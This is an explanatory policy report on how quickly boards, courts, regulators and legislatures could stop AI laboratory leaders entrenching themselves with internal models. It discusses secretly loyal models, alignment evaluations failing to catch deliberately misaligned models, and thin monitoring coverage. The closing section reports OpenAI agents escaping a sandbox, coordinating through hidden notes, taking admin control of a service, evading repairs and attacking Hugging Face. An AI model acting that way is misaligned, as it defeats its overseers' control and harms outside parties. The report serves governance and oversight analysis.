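# How fast boards, regulators, courts and legislatures can stop AI-enabled misconduct by a laboratory's leaders

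## Who could receive a warning and what each can order

A frontier AI company builds the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, according to The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Few organisations can pay to train models on that scale, and a small number of people run each one.

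An AI company's best model is often one that the public cannot use yet. Companies test and adjust new models in house for weeks or months before release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. Anthropic used it internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, and then gave it only to a small set of cybersecurity partners. OpenAI kept GPT-4 in house for about six months before releasing it. The delay before release has probably shrunk for more recent models, though companies often don't say how long it is. Staff may also have "helpful-only" versions without the public product's safety filters, and internal models often have access to the company's code, training systems and security controls. A company's leaders can therefore have temporary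 use of a model that is more capable than any available outside and refuses fewer requests.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists the concentration of power within laboratories among the concerns that internal deployment raises. *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research organisation Forethought in April 2025, argues that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy, and counts the leaders of AI projects among the most likely to try. Its argument concerns AI far more capable than the models of 2025. But leaders could do serious damage well short of a coup through what this report calls entrenchment, which means using their models to make themselves hard to remove, overrule or correct.

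Suppose an employee sees the leaders doing this and warns someone. The recipient can stop them only by having the power to issue an order and getting that order into effect before the point of no return, the moment after which no available order could restore the earlier distribution of control. Whether the order comes in time depends on how fast the leaders could entrench themselves and on the response time, which runs from the first wrongful act to the moment an order against it takes effect.

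### Why the warning would probably come from inside

Outsiders see little of what a company does with an unreleased model. SB 53 makes large developers send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it does not specify what information companies should disclose about the models they use internally. The federal government asks for early access to new models under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026. Companies may decline, and the order says it creates no licensing or preclearance requirement, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026), a monthly review of Washington policy. In September, CBS News's *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had not published its testing framework, and that neither the government nor the companies had to say who had taken part.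 The framework deals with models on their way to release, so it would miss a model that a leader kept unreleased for private ends.

The remaining source of warnings is the staff. An engineer might notice a large block of computing capacity going to a project with no named owner, or see that the list of people with access to the newest model has shrunk to four. Someone who prepares training data might find examples in it that nobody on the team wrote. Each of these could have an innocent explanation, but nobody outside the laboratory would see them at all. Forethought adds that this source of warnings could disappear as AI systems take over the work of the people who might have spoken up.

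In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. He and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". One of their complaints was that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, while the risks they feared were not yet illegal. A warning about entrenchment could go unprotected for the same reason, since leaders who reserve a model for themselves may break no law.

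*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines whistleblower protections as legal safeguards that prohibit retaliation against people who report wrongdoing in an organisation. These protections do not require the person who receives a report to act on it, or give that person the power to do so. A federal bill for AI, the Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, was still pending in Congress in November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It would protect contractors as well as current and former employees. California's law does not cover contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour.

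### The recipients

A recipient is a person or body that can receive an insider's warning and has some power to act on it. There are five main kinds.

The board of directors is the recipient closest to the employee. In company law it ranks above the chief executive, whom it can appoint or dismiss. A board can, by majority vote, stop a project, withdraw someone's access to a model, open an inquiry or remove an executive. Its decisions bind the company's officers and staff.

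A court can issue an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something. It binds the parties to the case and anyone who knows of the order and acts together with them. A judge can punish disobedience as contempt of court, with fines or jail.

A regulator is a public body that a statute puts in charge of an industry or a kind of conduct. For example, the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees the securities markets. A regulator can usually demand documents and seek penalties from anyone under its authority. Its statute determines whether it can order conduct to stop or must ask a judge for that order.

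Government departments are part of the executive branch and answer to a minister or, in the United States, a cabinet secretary. Some can issue emergency orders, which take effect before the affected party has had a full hearing. These orders bind whoever they are addressed to, but only for purposes the underlying law allows.

The last possible recipient is the legislature, whose laws bind everyone in its territory, including regulators and departments. Its committees can also issue subpoenas, which legally require the people they name to testify or produce documents, but a committee cannot order a company to switch off a model.

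### Hearing, investigating, ordering and enforcing

Few recipients of a warning have all four of these powers in full: to hear it, to investigate, to order a stop and to enforce that order. People who say that a warning should "go to the authorities" tend to conflate them. The power to hear a warning means only that the employee may lawfully speak to the recipient. A body that can investigate can obtain records, logs and testimony from unwilling people. One that can order a stop can issue a command based on a finding, and one that can enforce the order can penalize disobedience or make it impossible.

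| Recipient | Hear | Investigate | Order a stop | Enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board of directors | Yes | Company records and staff | Yes, by vote, inside the company | Dismissal and loss of access, if staff carry them out |
| Court | Only in a case that someone has filed | Can make the parties hand over evidence | Yes, by injunction | Contempt: fines or jail |
| Regulator | Yes | Within its remit | Depends on its statute | Penalties, often through a lawsuit |
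| Government department | Yes | Where a law allows | Yes, where a law allows emergency orders | Civil and criminal penalties |
| Legislature | Yes | By subpoena | Only by passing a law | Mostly leaves this to other bodies |

In California, the authorities that can receive a warning may lack clear power to act on it. Section 1107.1 of the state's Labor Code, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They are protected when they take a warning to the Attorney General (the state's chief law officer), a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives the companies' own incident reports. But LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds that the Office lacks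 clear powers to make a company change its behaviour, that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. The text of SB 53 posted by the law firm Sidley also exempts covered employees' reports from the state's public records law, which protects the employees but prevents legislators and journalists from simply requesting the reports.

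SB 53 lets covered employees report a "catastrophic risk" even where nobody has broken the law, but it defines that as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. LawAI notes that a cyberattack or theft which a human directs the model to commit falls outside the definition, however large it is. Most of what leaders might do to entrench themselves using a model would therefore fall outside it too, because they would be directing the model.

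In California, the employee's better route is probably to report a breach of the developer's own risk framework. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, and they may not make materially false statements about those risks. If the leaders' private use of a model breaches the framework, it breaks the law, and any employee who reports it is protected, not only a covered one. The Attorney General can then sue, but the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which the leaders of a company with $500 million in revenue could treat as a running cost.

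Internal reporting channels have a weakness when a complaint is about the chief executive, because the people who read it first may also represent the company. SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting process for covered employees and to keep the board informed of the reports. But *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, an article in the publication Transformer, observed that OpenAI's whistleblower channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to respond on the company's behalf.

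The US Commerce Department is the clearest example of a body that can both issue an order and enforce it. On June 12, 2026, it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could have access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, which described it as the most significant US intervention in an AI company's operations up to then. A warning from another US company, rather than from an employee, seems to have prompted the letter. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, published on Mondaq by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites public reporting that the company had told senior officials about a way around the models' safeguards.

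Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the order in effect made it disable both models for all its customers. But the order applied only to foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Although powerful, it did not restrain American executives, who could have kept using both models inside the company without breaching it. Its legal basis was also uncertain. Export control experts told Reuters that the rules do not control remote access, which is how customers normally use AI models (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, published by The Straits Times, 2026).

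Legislators can receive warnings about almost anything, and a public warning reaches all of them at once. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving the industry and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing ahead irresponsibly. Members of both parties called for new rules, but those calls did not bind anyone (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*, 2026). In November a cross-party group of House members launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a rapid-response body for AI malfunctions. Its planned role is to assess causes and inform Congress. The same month a group of business leaders asked for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, which suggests that the government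 does not clearly have that authority already.

One proposal deliberately separates the power to receive warnings from the power to halt a model. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, summarises a draft federal bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress. Registered outside evaluators would review each developer and report imminent dangers to the Commerce Department. The department could not halt a model itself and would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to do so. No other federal agency could suspend a model. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control, so this bill, too, would not cover leaders quietly entrenching themselves by other means.

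### A court needs a case

A judge cannot act on a warning letter from an engineer. Someone entitled to sue must first file a case, name a defendant and ask for a remedy. In American federal courts, that person must normally show a concrete injury of their own, a requirement called standing. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic led to such a lawsuit. Mayer Brown reports that the plaintiff, Legion LegalTech, was a customer that had used Fable 5, had employees in Canada and wanted a court to cancel and block the order.

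An employee with a warning is in a weaker position than that customer. SB 53 lets whistleblowers sue over retaliation, and LawAI notes that they can seek an injunction. But the Act gives private persons no right to sue over a company's failure to comply with it. An engineer fired for speaking up could therefore ask a judge for her job back, but could not use the Act to ask the judge to stop the conduct she warned about. To do that, she would need another legal claim of her own, or would have to persuade someone who has one, such as the Attorney General, a director or a shareholder, to sue.

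## How quickly leaders could entrench themselves with frontier models

Persuading a director or the Attorney General to sue takes time, and only some of the ways leaders could abuse a model can safely be left until a trial.

### Entrenchment and ordinary misconduct

Suppose a chief executive trades shares for himself using the company's unreleased model and confidential data about its customers. He is probably committing a crime, and prosecutors might need three years to prove it. The delay harms the people he traded against, but it doesn't change who has authority over him. After three years, the board can still dismiss him and a court can still make him repay the money.

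Entrenchment makes misconduct harder to correct. If an executive changes the company's bylaws (its internal rules) so that the board can no longer dismiss him, the directors lose the power they would have used against him. Every further month gives him time to replace the people who objected. Even an executive with good motives, who reserves a powerful model for himself because he fears theft, could end up with an advantage over his board that it can't take back.

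The point of no return depends on which orders are available. A judge can void a vote and reinstate the old directors, so the capture of a board can usually be reversed. It may become irreversible once the new directors have sent the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to a company in a country where the judge's orders have no force. The point can also differ between institutions. Once leaders have replaced the directors, the board can no longer stop them, but a court could still undo what they did.

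### Forethought's three risk factors

Someone who wants to hold on to power normally needs soldiers, officials or staff, any of whom can refuse. Forethought argues that advanced AI could remove this need and describes three risk factors.

One way leaders could entrench themselves is with an AI workforce that openly obeys whoever leads the institution. A human employee who dislikes an instruction can refuse it, resign or call a journalist. Forethought imagines a company that replaces its senior engineers with an AI system trained to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits, but managers reply that these would hurt productivity. The system would then carry out orders that were wrong but lawful, which might include an order to make the next model favour the chief executive.

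Leaders could also entrench themselves through secret loyalty, where a model appears to serve its owner or users but advances one person's interests. Forethought thinks the most likely beneficiary is an executive at a leading AI project. If AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, one secretly loyal generation could pass the loyalty on to the next, and eventually to systems that governments and armies buy.

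The last is exclusive access, where a few people have AI that is far better than everyone else's at hacking, planning or persuasion. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or billions of copies of an expert-level system, if each copy needed no more computation than a human brain. Each copy might do a month's or even a year's thinking in a day.

These factors reinforce each other. An openly obedient AI workforce could build a secret loyalty into the next model without help from any human engineer, and outside auditors with weaker AI might fail to find it.

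Even with the far more capable AI that Forethought has in mind, loyal systems endanger a state only once its institutions use them. Forethought also judged that in April 2025 it would have been very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent model without colleagues noticing, because the work was laborious and the resulting deception easy to discover. But a company is a much smaller target than a country. A chief executive becomes irremovable once his directors, shareholders and staff, and perhaps one or two regulators, cannot act against him. The same three factors could therefore matter inside a laboratory well before they threaten a government.

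### A scenario with dates

Forethought gives few dates. Alex Kastner gave some in October 2025 in *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project. It borrows its timeline from *AI 2027*, the research group's best-known work, which forecasts very fast AI progress. In the scenario, the chief executive of a fictional company, OpenBrain, fears that the government is about to push him aside.

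| Date in the scenario | What happens | Time from the order |
|---|---|---|
| July 2027 | He discusses with an unrestricted internal model whether future models could be secretly loyal to him | About one month before |
| August 2027 | He gives the order, and the next model, Agent-4, is loyal to him before the company starts using it | – |
| Rest of 2027 | The President sets up an oversight committee, which takes away his special access | Up to four months |
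| Early 2028 | The government merges rival American projects into OpenBrain | Roughly five to seven months |
| Late 2028 | Agent-4's successor spreads through the economy, the government and the military | Roughly 14 to 16 months |

The government in this scenario moves quickly by ordinary standards, going from growing concern to a working committee with real authority over the company within about four months. The committee still fails, because its members rely on a model whose advice favours the man they are meant to restrain. The scenario puts him in "an essentially winning position" in August, more than a year before the public could see any effect.

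August was the point of no return only because nobody who could act knew what had happened. The chief executive needed extra permissions, which a few employees on the security and alignment teams granted. (Alignment is the work of making a model pursue the goals its developers intend.) If one of those employees had gone to the board in September, the directors might still have withdrawn Agent-4 and returned to an older model.

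The scenario is weak evidence about speed. Its dates are guesses that assume OpenBrain has hundreds of thousands of AI programmers better than any human by July 2027. It also assumes that the company leads its rivals by three to six months, and that developers can give a model the goals they want but can't confidently check which goals it has. The AI Futures Project admits that these last two assumptions are in tension. Its staff put the chance of a chief executive using AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, assuming AI systems don't themselves take over.

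### What AI agents did in 2026

Measurements from the laboratories are a better guide to what leaders could do now. Most of them concern agents, which are AI models that work through a task in many steps, for example by writing code, running it and fixing what fails. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic as saying that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at the company at any one time in August 2026. Anthropic also said that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development that month, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" work when it completes most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve. By November Claude was writing more than 90% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase.

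OpenAI ran around 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. If they all ran throughout, they worked 880,000 hours, about as many as one person works in 440 years. The agents produced 130 billion tokens (short pieces of text), which Pistillo and colleagues estimate would take one person 3,500 to 4,500 years of full-time reading. An investigator who seized the records of a run like that would need AI help just to find the relevant pages.

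The time AI agents spend running is a poor measure of the work they finish. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, said that the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. A later count was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times as many as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that 3.1 workdays means 24.8 hours of running time, often from agents working in parallel. Some of those hours go into work that fails.

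METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*). Yet employees using the strongest internal model said it made them around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Part of the gap exists because the company was already using AI before October 2025, so the two figures have different baselines. People also tend to overestimate their own gains. Even so, most of an individual's productivity gain seems to be lost before it reaches the company's results, and a chief executive with a private team of agents would probably see a similar loss.

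### Where agents still need people

OpenAI reported in September, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that over half of its agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, where the hours are the time a person would take. A November report with the same title gave success rates for agents working alone. From March to October, the rate rose from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks and from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks. Some of the rise may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate. Results also varied widely by kind of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one.

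Models look more capable on benchmarks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, about the longest METR's tests could measure. But everyday research often lacks the clear instructions and scoring methods that test tasks have. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work agents present as complete can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

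Suppose a leader's private plan had five consecutive steps, each as hard as one of OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks. If agents succeed at each step 35% of the time, the chance that all five would work on the first attempt is about 1 in 200. If he instead ran ten independent attempts at each step and kept the best, at least one attempt at a given step would succeed about 98.7% of the time, and the whole plan would work about 93% of the time. Repeated attempts only help if he can tell a good result from a bad one, which OpenAI's researchers spend much of their time doing. They don't help with steps he can take only once, such as approaching a director who might say no and then warn the others.

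People also slow down the work that agents do well. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint inside Anthropic, and Pistillo and colleagues quote the company as saying that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share *p* of a process *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. For example, a ten-week plan might need eight weeks for analysis and drafting and two for a shareholder vote. If AI makes the analysis and drafting 100 times faster (*p* = 0.8, *s* = 100), the whole plan goes 4.8 times faster but still takes just over two weeks, almost all of it waiting for the vote.

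Leaders could save some of this time by skipping staff review, though they'd make more mistakes. They would still have to wait for outsiders, because a bank has to release money, a state office has to accept a filing, and shareholders have to vote. Physical force would take even longer. Forethought accepts that building a significant armed force today takes many people and a long time, so others would notice and stop it, but it is concerned that AI and robots might one day do the work without those people.

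### Three hypothetical cases

How much these limits protect a company depends on what its leaders try to do. In the access case, they reserve the strongest internal model for themselves and run many copies for their own ends. In the loyalty case, they have the next model trained to secretly favour them. In the control case, they change directors, bylaws or voting rights before anyone can object. The times below are rough estimates for late 2026 and assume the leaders already have the normal authority of their jobs.

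| Case | Minutes to hours | Days to weeks | Months | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Change who may use the model; start thousands of copies | Produce plans, legal drafts and research on opponents | Turn these into lasting influence over investors, officials or rivals | Access, yes. Copied weights and knowledge already gained, no |
| Loyalty | Approve the work | Retrain an existing model | Build successors from it; have outside institutions come to rely on it | Yes, while a clean older model exists and people know which models to distrust |
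| Control | Pass a board vote or sign a written consent | Replace officers and lawyers | Win a shareholder vote at a listed company; get official approvals | Usually, through a court. Deals with outsiders are harder to reverse |

Leaders can start fastest by restricting access to a model, since changing permissions takes minutes. But staff would notice the same day if they lost a model they already used, and there would be an uproar. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing capacity. Leaders would find it easier to hold back a model that most staff had never used. Heavy use by one person might not look odd either. In October, a researcher at the 90th percentile of usage at OpenAI used $23,000 of agent work a day at list prices. At a company running 30,000 agents, a leader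 who took a tenth of them would have 3,000, and the computing bill for those agents could look like that of another research project.

A board could restore everyone's access just as quickly. By then the copies might have found serious flaws in other people's software, or worked out which directors were short of money, and no order can make the leaders forget what they have learned. If the leaders already knew what they wanted to find out, the point of no return could come within days. It might never come if the copies produced only mediocre strategy memos, which seems more likely on current evidence, but the success rates above more than doubled in seven months for the longer tasks.

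Making a model loyal to a leader takes longer because it requires training, though retraining an existing model might take days or weeks. New models also arrive quickly. According to The Indian Express, METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic models whose training finished in July, in August to September, and in September to October. If a company uses each model to help build the next, a loyalty trained into one could reach its successor within a month or two.

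For now the leaders would need skilled engineers to help. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). Infobae reports that OpenAI's post-training researchers, who shape how its models behave, credited humans with every idea they named as contributing to the company's two latest models. Each engineer who helped would be a potential witness. If they all kept quiet, testing might not expose the model's loyalty to the leaders. Pistillo and colleagues say that standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish ordinary production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. This weakens Forethought's 2025 reassurance that such deception was easy to discover.

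If someone does find out, the company can go back to an older model, though it would lose some months of progress. This gets harder with each generation, because the newer models may have written much of the company's code and generated training data for other models. Someone would have to decide how much of that code and data to throw away.

AI speeds up the decisive step least in the control case, because company law has long let people with enough votes act quickly. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, holders of a majority of the votes can often act by written consent, without a meeting, unless the company's charter forbids it. In the 2018 dispute over CBS, the American broadcaster, both sides tried to change the balance of votes within days, without the help of language models. But AI could shorten the preparation. Lawyers might spend weeks looking for a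 gap in the bylaws and drafting the resolutions, and each lawyer is another person who knows about the plan. With a capable model, two executives could do much of this work over a weekend, and the other directors might not hear of the plan until it was already in force.

A control change is also the easiest to reverse, since it leaves signed documents that a court can void. It becomes more dangerous when combined with the others, because a board that the leaders had filled with friends would be unlikely to ask who was using the newest model or to approve an outside audit of that model's loyalties.

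### If the leaders go slowly

Careful leaders might choose to move slowly, because sudden changes in access or computing use and late-night board meetings attract attention. If they spread the work over a year, a regulator's ability to issue an order within a day would be of little use, because the regulator wouldn't know there was anything to stop. On this view, the outcome depends on whether anyone detects the misconduct, rather than on how quickly boards and courts can act.

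According to Pistillo and colleagues, OpenAI's figures imply that its monitoring escalates only between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of its agents' coding sessions for human review. Those checks look mainly for agents that misbehave, and an agent that faithfully carries out a chief executive's improper request may not look like one. Outsiders see less, even when a company gives them unusual access. METR had what it called "unprecedented access to internal data" at Anthropic for about 11 weeks, but the company's redactions limited what METR could publish, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Pistillo and colleagues add that a planned check of how much computing capacity went to safety work was dropped from the assessment midway. An outsider trying to detect leaders misusing their access to models would want a similar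 check.

Going slowly is also risky for the leaders. If each week carried an independent 5% chance that someone noticed and reported the plan, it would have about an even chance of lasting three months and only a 7% chance of lasting a year. The weeks wouldn't really be independent, because a plan that nobody noticed in its first month may be well hidden, and the people most likely to object may leave. But staff change teams and new models go through new tests, either of which could expose the plan. Agents also don't reliably stay within their instructions, as OpenAI's agents showed when they attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026. A private run that went wrong in that way could expose whoever started it.

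The leaders may not get to choose their pace either. The chief executive in the AI Futures Project scenario acts in August because he expects the government to step in soon, and he decides to work out later how to use his loyal models. Forethought similarly expects that many people who seize power would do so because an opportunity came up. A plan made in a month will be less well hidden than one developed over three years.

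Detection doesn't guarantee a response. The AI Futures Project also describes a version in which the model's loyalty is only partly hidden. The chief executive shapes the company's model specification, the document that sets out how its models should behave, so that unclear cases are resolved in his favour. Employees notice, but they are loyal to him or think they lack the power to intervene. Even a warning that reached a director in the first week might achieve nothing if the director had no way to act on it.

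The speed at which leaders can entrench themselves matters most after an employee has warned others about them. Leaders who were moving slowly to stay hidden no longer have that reason once they learn of the warning, and they could try to finish in hours what they had planned to spread over months. If they held a majority of the votes and had already drafted the papers, they could replace the board before it met.

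## What makes up the response time, and what the incidents of 2026 show

Most of the response time may pass before any director, judge or official has something to decide. For example, being able to meet within an hour helps a board little if the warning takes three weeks to reach it.

The response time has six stages. The first is detection, which lasts until someone who could report the conduct notices it. The length of this stage is the detection lag. Reporting lasts until a recipient has the warning, and includes the days an employee spends wondering whether she has misunderstood, looking for a lawyer and choosing whom to tell. During verification, the recipient finds out whether the warning is true. The fourth stage is the decision, and the fifth is the order, which someone has to draft, sign and deliver. The last stage is compliance, when someone withdraws the leaders' access or reinstates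 the old directors.

Write *R* for the response time and *T* for the time from the first wrongful act to the point of no return. Then:

*R* = detection + reporting + verification + decision + order + compliance

A response can prevent entrenchment only if *R* is smaller than *T*. Even then it may fail, for example because the order covers the wrong model. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar condition in its definition of control, which requires people who can step in "while intervention can still alter the outcome".

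### A hypothetical example in days

Suppose a chief executive has reserved his company's strongest model for himself, and an engineer eventually reports him. The number of days at each stage is hypothetical.

| Stage | Nobody notices at first | An insider knows from the start | The insider also has evidence that takes 2 days to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Reporting | 3 | 3 | 3 |
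| Verification | 14 | 14 | 2 |
| Decision | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Order | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Compliance | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 21 | 9 |

In the slowest version, the engineer notices after ten days and takes three more to report it. The recipient then needs two weeks to obtain the company's access logs and find someone who can interpret them. If the engineer was in the room when the chief executive gave the instruction, there is no detection lag and the total falls to 21 days. If she can also hand over records that an outsider can check in two days, it falls to nine.

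Halving only the decision stage would save one day. When officials say they can issue an order within 24 hours, they are usually talking about one of the 31 days. Even if the recipient could decide, issue the order and enforce it instantly, 27 days would remain, so Amdahl's law limits the recipients as well as the leaders.

The time saved depends on how long each step takes. If checking the evidence took a day and the directors took two weeks to agree, a faster decision would help most. But verification is likely to be slow whenever the only good evidence is on the company's own computers.

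The example also treats the point of no return as fixed, though the leaders may be able to bring it forward. Suppose they had planned to finish in 30 days, leaving ample time for a nine-day response. On day 3 the recipient asks the company for its access logs, and the leaders hear about it. If they can finish in two days by hurrying, the point of no return moves to day 5, and the order takes effect four days too late, on day 9. Evidence that a recipient can check without contacting the company therefore saves the 12 days shown in the table and also avoids giving the leaders a reason to hurry.

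### The argument from speed

If entrenchment can be this fast and responses this slow, it might seem that nobody could ever stop it. The argument runs as follows:

1. Leaders can complete their entrenchment within days or weeks.
2. Every recipient needs longer than that, counting all six stages.
3. Once entrenchment is complete, no later order can undo it.
4. Therefore no recipient can prevent it.

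The conclusion follows if the premises are all true of the same scheme and each recipient acts alone, with a single order. But few schemes are both that fast and that hard to undo. Leaders can capture a board quickly, but this is usually reversible. A secret loyalty takes months to become irreversible. The argument applies best to schemes in which leaders send a model's weights beyond the reach of any court, or quickly learn something that gives them a lasting hold over the people who could remove them.

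So the argument shows at most that some schemes are too fast to stop. That is still worrying, because the leaders can choose one of those schemes.

### Partial freezes, parallel action and punishment

A recipient doesn't have to stop everything at once. Suppose the leaders need 14 days to finish and the full response takes 21. On day 5 the board withdraws their access to the model for 20 days while it investigates. If this halts all their work, they still have nine days of work left when the freeze ends on day 25, so they can't finish before day 34. The final order takes effect on day 21, well before then.

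A partial freeze can be enough. If it halves the leaders' pace, their remaining nine days of work take 18, and they finish on day 23, two days after the order. If it slows them by only a quarter, the work takes 12 days, and they finish on day 17, four days before the order.

A board could reasonably impose a freeze on weaker evidence than it would want before dismissing someone, since losing access to a model for a few weeks does little harm to an innocent executive. That shortens verification, the longest stage in the example. The argument from speed therefore depends on a stronger premise, that every recipient is too slow to impose even a useful partial freeze, which is much harder to believe. But a freeze only helps if it blocks most of the routes the leaders could take, and whoever imposes it may not yet know those routes.

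An employee could also warn several recipients on the same day. If each worked alone, the response would take as long as the fastest of them needed, so warning them all would achieve nothing if every one was too slow. If they divide the work, they may be fast enough together even though each is too slow alone. For example, an outside evaluator might be able to check the evidence in two days but have no power to order anything, while a government department could issue an order in a day but would need two weeks to check the evidence itself. With an insider who knows from the start, the department alone would take 21 days and the evaluator alone would never stop anyone, but together they could do it in nine days. However, the leaders are more likely to hear of the warning when more people know about it.

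Punishment can deter misconduct even when it is slow. A chief executive who expects that misconduct would put him in prison three years later may never attempt it. But a leader who succeeds in entrenching himself may escape the people who would have punished him. If he believes he has a 90% chance of escaping, the punishment would have to be more than nine times as bad for him as success would be good in order to deter him. Even that might not stop someone who expects to lose his position anyway.

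The threat probably works better on the people whose help the leader needs. An engineer or lawyer has less to gain than he does and can't count on his protection if the scheme fails. If enough of them refuse, the scheme may take months longer or never begin. Deterrence could therefore make fast schemes rarer, but it isn't evidence that any recipient could stop a scheme already under way.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

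Nobody has publicly documented a case of entrenchment at an AI company, so there is no record of how long it takes to detect. But in 2026 several companies had to find out what their AI agents had done during training and testing. No leader intended these acts, so the incidents show how quickly companies detect and disclose misconduct when they have less to hide than guilty leaders would.

The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face. Months before it, OpenAI's agents had started leaving one another notes in an internal service meant to supply them with software packages. By May 26, some had used that service to reach the internet from an environment designed to prevent such access. An internal team noticed some of this at around the same time, according to OpenAI's August technical report. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*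 adds that the company's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, which may be partly why the behaviour didn't cause more alarm.

On June 27 a security tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced it to a test of the models' hacking abilities, but those on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. A week later the agents' activity knocked the package service offline. Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. On July 5 and 6 the responders rebuilt it and closed the routes they knew about. Testing resumed on July 7. Early on July 8 agents reached the internet again, and later that day they set up a new message board.

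OpenAI's repairs were a partial freeze, and the agents got around them within about a day after the tests restarted. The responders had blocked the old routes without knowing how much the agents depended on communicating with each other. A board that took away a chief executive's access to one model could make a similar mistake if he still had a second copy or a loyal engineer with access.

The attack on Hugging Face ran from July 11 to 13. Once the agents could run their own code on one of the company's machines, they took less than 13 hours to gain administrator-level access to several of its systems. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. The company announced the breach on July 16 without knowing who was responsible.

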